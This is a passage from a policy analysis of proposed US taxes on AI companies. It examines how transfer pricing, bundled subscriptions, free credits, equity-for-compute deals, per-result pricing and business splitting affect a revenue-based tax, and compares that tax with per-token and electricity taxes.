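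### How far H.R. 10044 closes the gap

H.R. 10044 has two safeguards against low internal prices. Its 3 percent revenue tax applies to certain related-party transactions, and the tax owed can't be less than 2 percent of the tokens' fair market value.

Because the base includes related-party transactions, the developer can't ignore its affiliate altogether. But if the Treasury accepts the $32.4 million on the invoice, the tax is still $972,000. Andrew Leahy, in a column quoted by Parker (2026) in *Tax News & Views Weekly Roundup*, calls this part of the base "related-party value", which could instead mean an arm's-length value. In that case, the authority would have to choose a figure from something like the table above.

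The token part works better if the developer sells only to its affiliate. At the list price, the tokens are worth $100 million, and 2 percent of that is $2 million, twice what the developer would otherwise owe. The token part stops making a difference once the developer persuades the Treasury that the tokens are worth less than $48.6 million, one and a half times the price it charged. All three discounts in the table would together reduce their value to $45 million.

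Outside sales weaken the safeguard much more, because the bill compares totals for the whole company. Suppose the developer also sells $1 billion of tokens to strangers at market prices:

- 2 percent of all token value: 0.02 × $1.1 billion = $22 million
- 3 percent of the other base: 0.03 × $1.0324 billion = $30.97 million

The developer pays $30.97 million. It would have paid $33 million if it had charged its affiliate the list price. The token part recovers none of the difference, even if everyone agrees that the tokens were worth $100 million.

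Internal use gets the same protection. If I is the market value of the tokens a developer uses itself and S is its outside sales at market prices, the token part exceeds the revenue part only when

0.02 × (S + I) > 0.03 × S, or I > S/2

A developer with $10 billion in outside sales could therefore use $5 billion of its own inference without paying more tax. Congress could close this gap by setting both rates at 3 percent. But a developer's bill would then depend on the value of every token it processed, whereas an ordinary seller's bill now depends mostly on its invoices.

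It is also unclear whether internal use would count at all, because PRIA and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar differ on whether the bill covers unsold tokens. Leahy's column refers to tokens processed "in covered transactions", and a developer that uses its own model could argue that it has made no transaction.

The Treasury could avoid many disputes by valuing internal use at the average price that unrelated customers paid for the same model in the same quarter. If that average were $2.80 per million tokens, the affiliate's 20 trillion tokens would be worth $56 million. This resembles Norway's norm price for oil. The Treasury would still need another method for models that outsiders can't buy. A developer could also lower the average by selling a large amount cheaply to a friendly customer.

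### Deals between unrelated companies

Unrelated companies usually agree on a real price, but it may not be a price for AI.

#### AI inside a subscription

Until January 2025, Google charged businesses $12 a month per employee for a standard version of its office software and another $20 for its Gemini assistant. It then included the assistant in the standard plan and raised the price to $14. A company with 1,000 employees pays $168,000 a year for that plan. The part that counts as AI depends on the method:

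| Method | AI part of the yearly bill | 3% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier price of the assistant alone | $240,000 | $7,200 |
| Divide $14 in proportion to the earlier separate prices | $105,000 | $3,150 |
| Count only the price increase | $24,000 | $720 |

The assistant's earlier standalone price is higher than the current price of the whole subscription, so it can't be the right figure for the assistant's share of the bill. Dividing the bill in proportion to separate prices is close to what accounting rules already require for bundles. This works as long as a recent separate price exists, but sellers can stop offering the assistant on its own.

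The problem arises mainly when the software company runs its own model. If the company buys tokens from an independent provider, the sale has a price, and a tax on the provider would cover it. A company such as Google, which owns both the model and the office software, makes no such purchase.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to tax AI companies would require mixed businesses to separate their AI and non-AI operations, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. This might divide Google's revenue more clearly, but if the two parts kept the same owner, they would still set a transfer price between them.

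#### Free credits and payment in shares

Providers often give young companies free credits to attract them. A startup that receives $100,000 of credits can use 20 billion tokens at $5 per million, but a percentage tax on its payments would collect nothing because it paid nothing. If it pays $900,000 and gets another $100,000 of use free, it has received a 10 percent discount, and taxing the $900,000 is reasonable. Credits are more suspicious when the startup gives something else in return, such as its customer data or a promise not to use a rival.

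Cloud companies can also exchange computing for shares. Much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was reportedly cloud computing rather than cash. If a cloud company provides computing with a list price of $1 billion in exchange for shares in a private AI developer, a 3 percent tax on the cloud company's revenue should apply to the value of the shares. The tax would be $30 million if the shares are worth $1 billion, but $21 million if an appraiser values them at $700 million.

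The companies could instead exchange cash. The cloud company buys $1 billion of shares, and the developer spends the money on computing. This produces an invoice, but the companies negotiated the price of computing along with the price of the shares, so a high price for one can make up for a high price for the other.

The arm's-length rule might help here even without majority ownership. Chambers explains that American rules use a flexible test of whether one company controls another, so the IRS could argue that an investor with a large minority stake has enough influence to count as controlling the company. The IRS would have to show this for each deal.

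#### Charging by result

Some companies sell AI by the completed task. The software company Intercom has charged 99 cents for each customer query its AI agent resolves. Suppose a provider with its own model sells on the same terms, and the tokens for one query would cost 10 cents at list price. A 3 percent tax on the full charge would be about 3 cents, ten times the 0.3 cents due if only the tokens were taxed.

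This arrangement could raise more revenue than ordinary token sales, because the price is closer to what the work is worth. The provider would have reason to argue that most of the 99 cents pays for its software and expertise. The provider also charges nothing when the agent fails. If the agent resolves two of every three queries, the tokens it used on the third have no separate price, although the charge for the other two presumably covers their cost.

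#### Splitting a business

Several proposals, including the token tax of Irwin and colleagues, exempt small companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, sets its threshold at $200 million in AI receipts. If a 3 percent tax used the same threshold, a company with $600 million in receipts would owe $18 million, but it would owe nothing if it were split into four companies with $150 million each.

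The usual answer is to count companies under common control as one. Steptoe's *One Big Beautiful Bill*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 tax legislation, describes such a rule for executive pay, under which a corporation adds up what every member of its group pays an executive before applying the $1 million limit on deductions. Many American rules of this kind count a subsidiary only if its parent owns at least 80 percent, so an AI company could sell 21 percent of each subsidiary to outsiders to avoid being combined with them. A lower ownership threshold would make this harder, because the owners would have to give up real control.

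### How a per-unit tax compares

A charge of 50 cents per million tokens on the affiliate's 20 trillion tokens is $10 million, whatever price the two companies set. The table compares that charge with a 3 percent tax under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | 3% of the price | 50 cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses its own model | Needs an estimated price | Needs no price, but the law must cover unsold tokens |
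| Affiliate pays cost plus 8% | Falls from $3 million to $0.97 million | $10 million at any price |
| AI inside a subscription | Depends on how the seller divides the fee | Applies if the seller counts the assistant's tokens |
| $100,000 of free credits | Nothing | $10,000 |
| Computing exchanged for shares | Depends on the value of the shares | Applies when the developer uses the computing to process tokens |
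| Charge for each resolved query | Applies to the full charge or only part of it | Covers failed attempts too |
| Business split to stay below a threshold | Avoided unless the law combines the companies | The same |

A per-unit tax handles artificial prices better. But Mark Cuban's version resembles a sales tax, according to Digital Today, so it might also leave a developer's own research untaxed. A version that covered unsold tokens would rely entirely on the developer's own count, and Wamhoff and colleagues object to taxing a measurement that companies control.

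An electricity tax can be calculated without a price or a token count. The 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in H.R. 10102 would apply equally to a developer's research, its affiliates' requests and its free products. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe $8.76 million, however its owner divided the work. The exception, as Wamhoff and colleagues note, is power generated on site, which utilities don't monitor.
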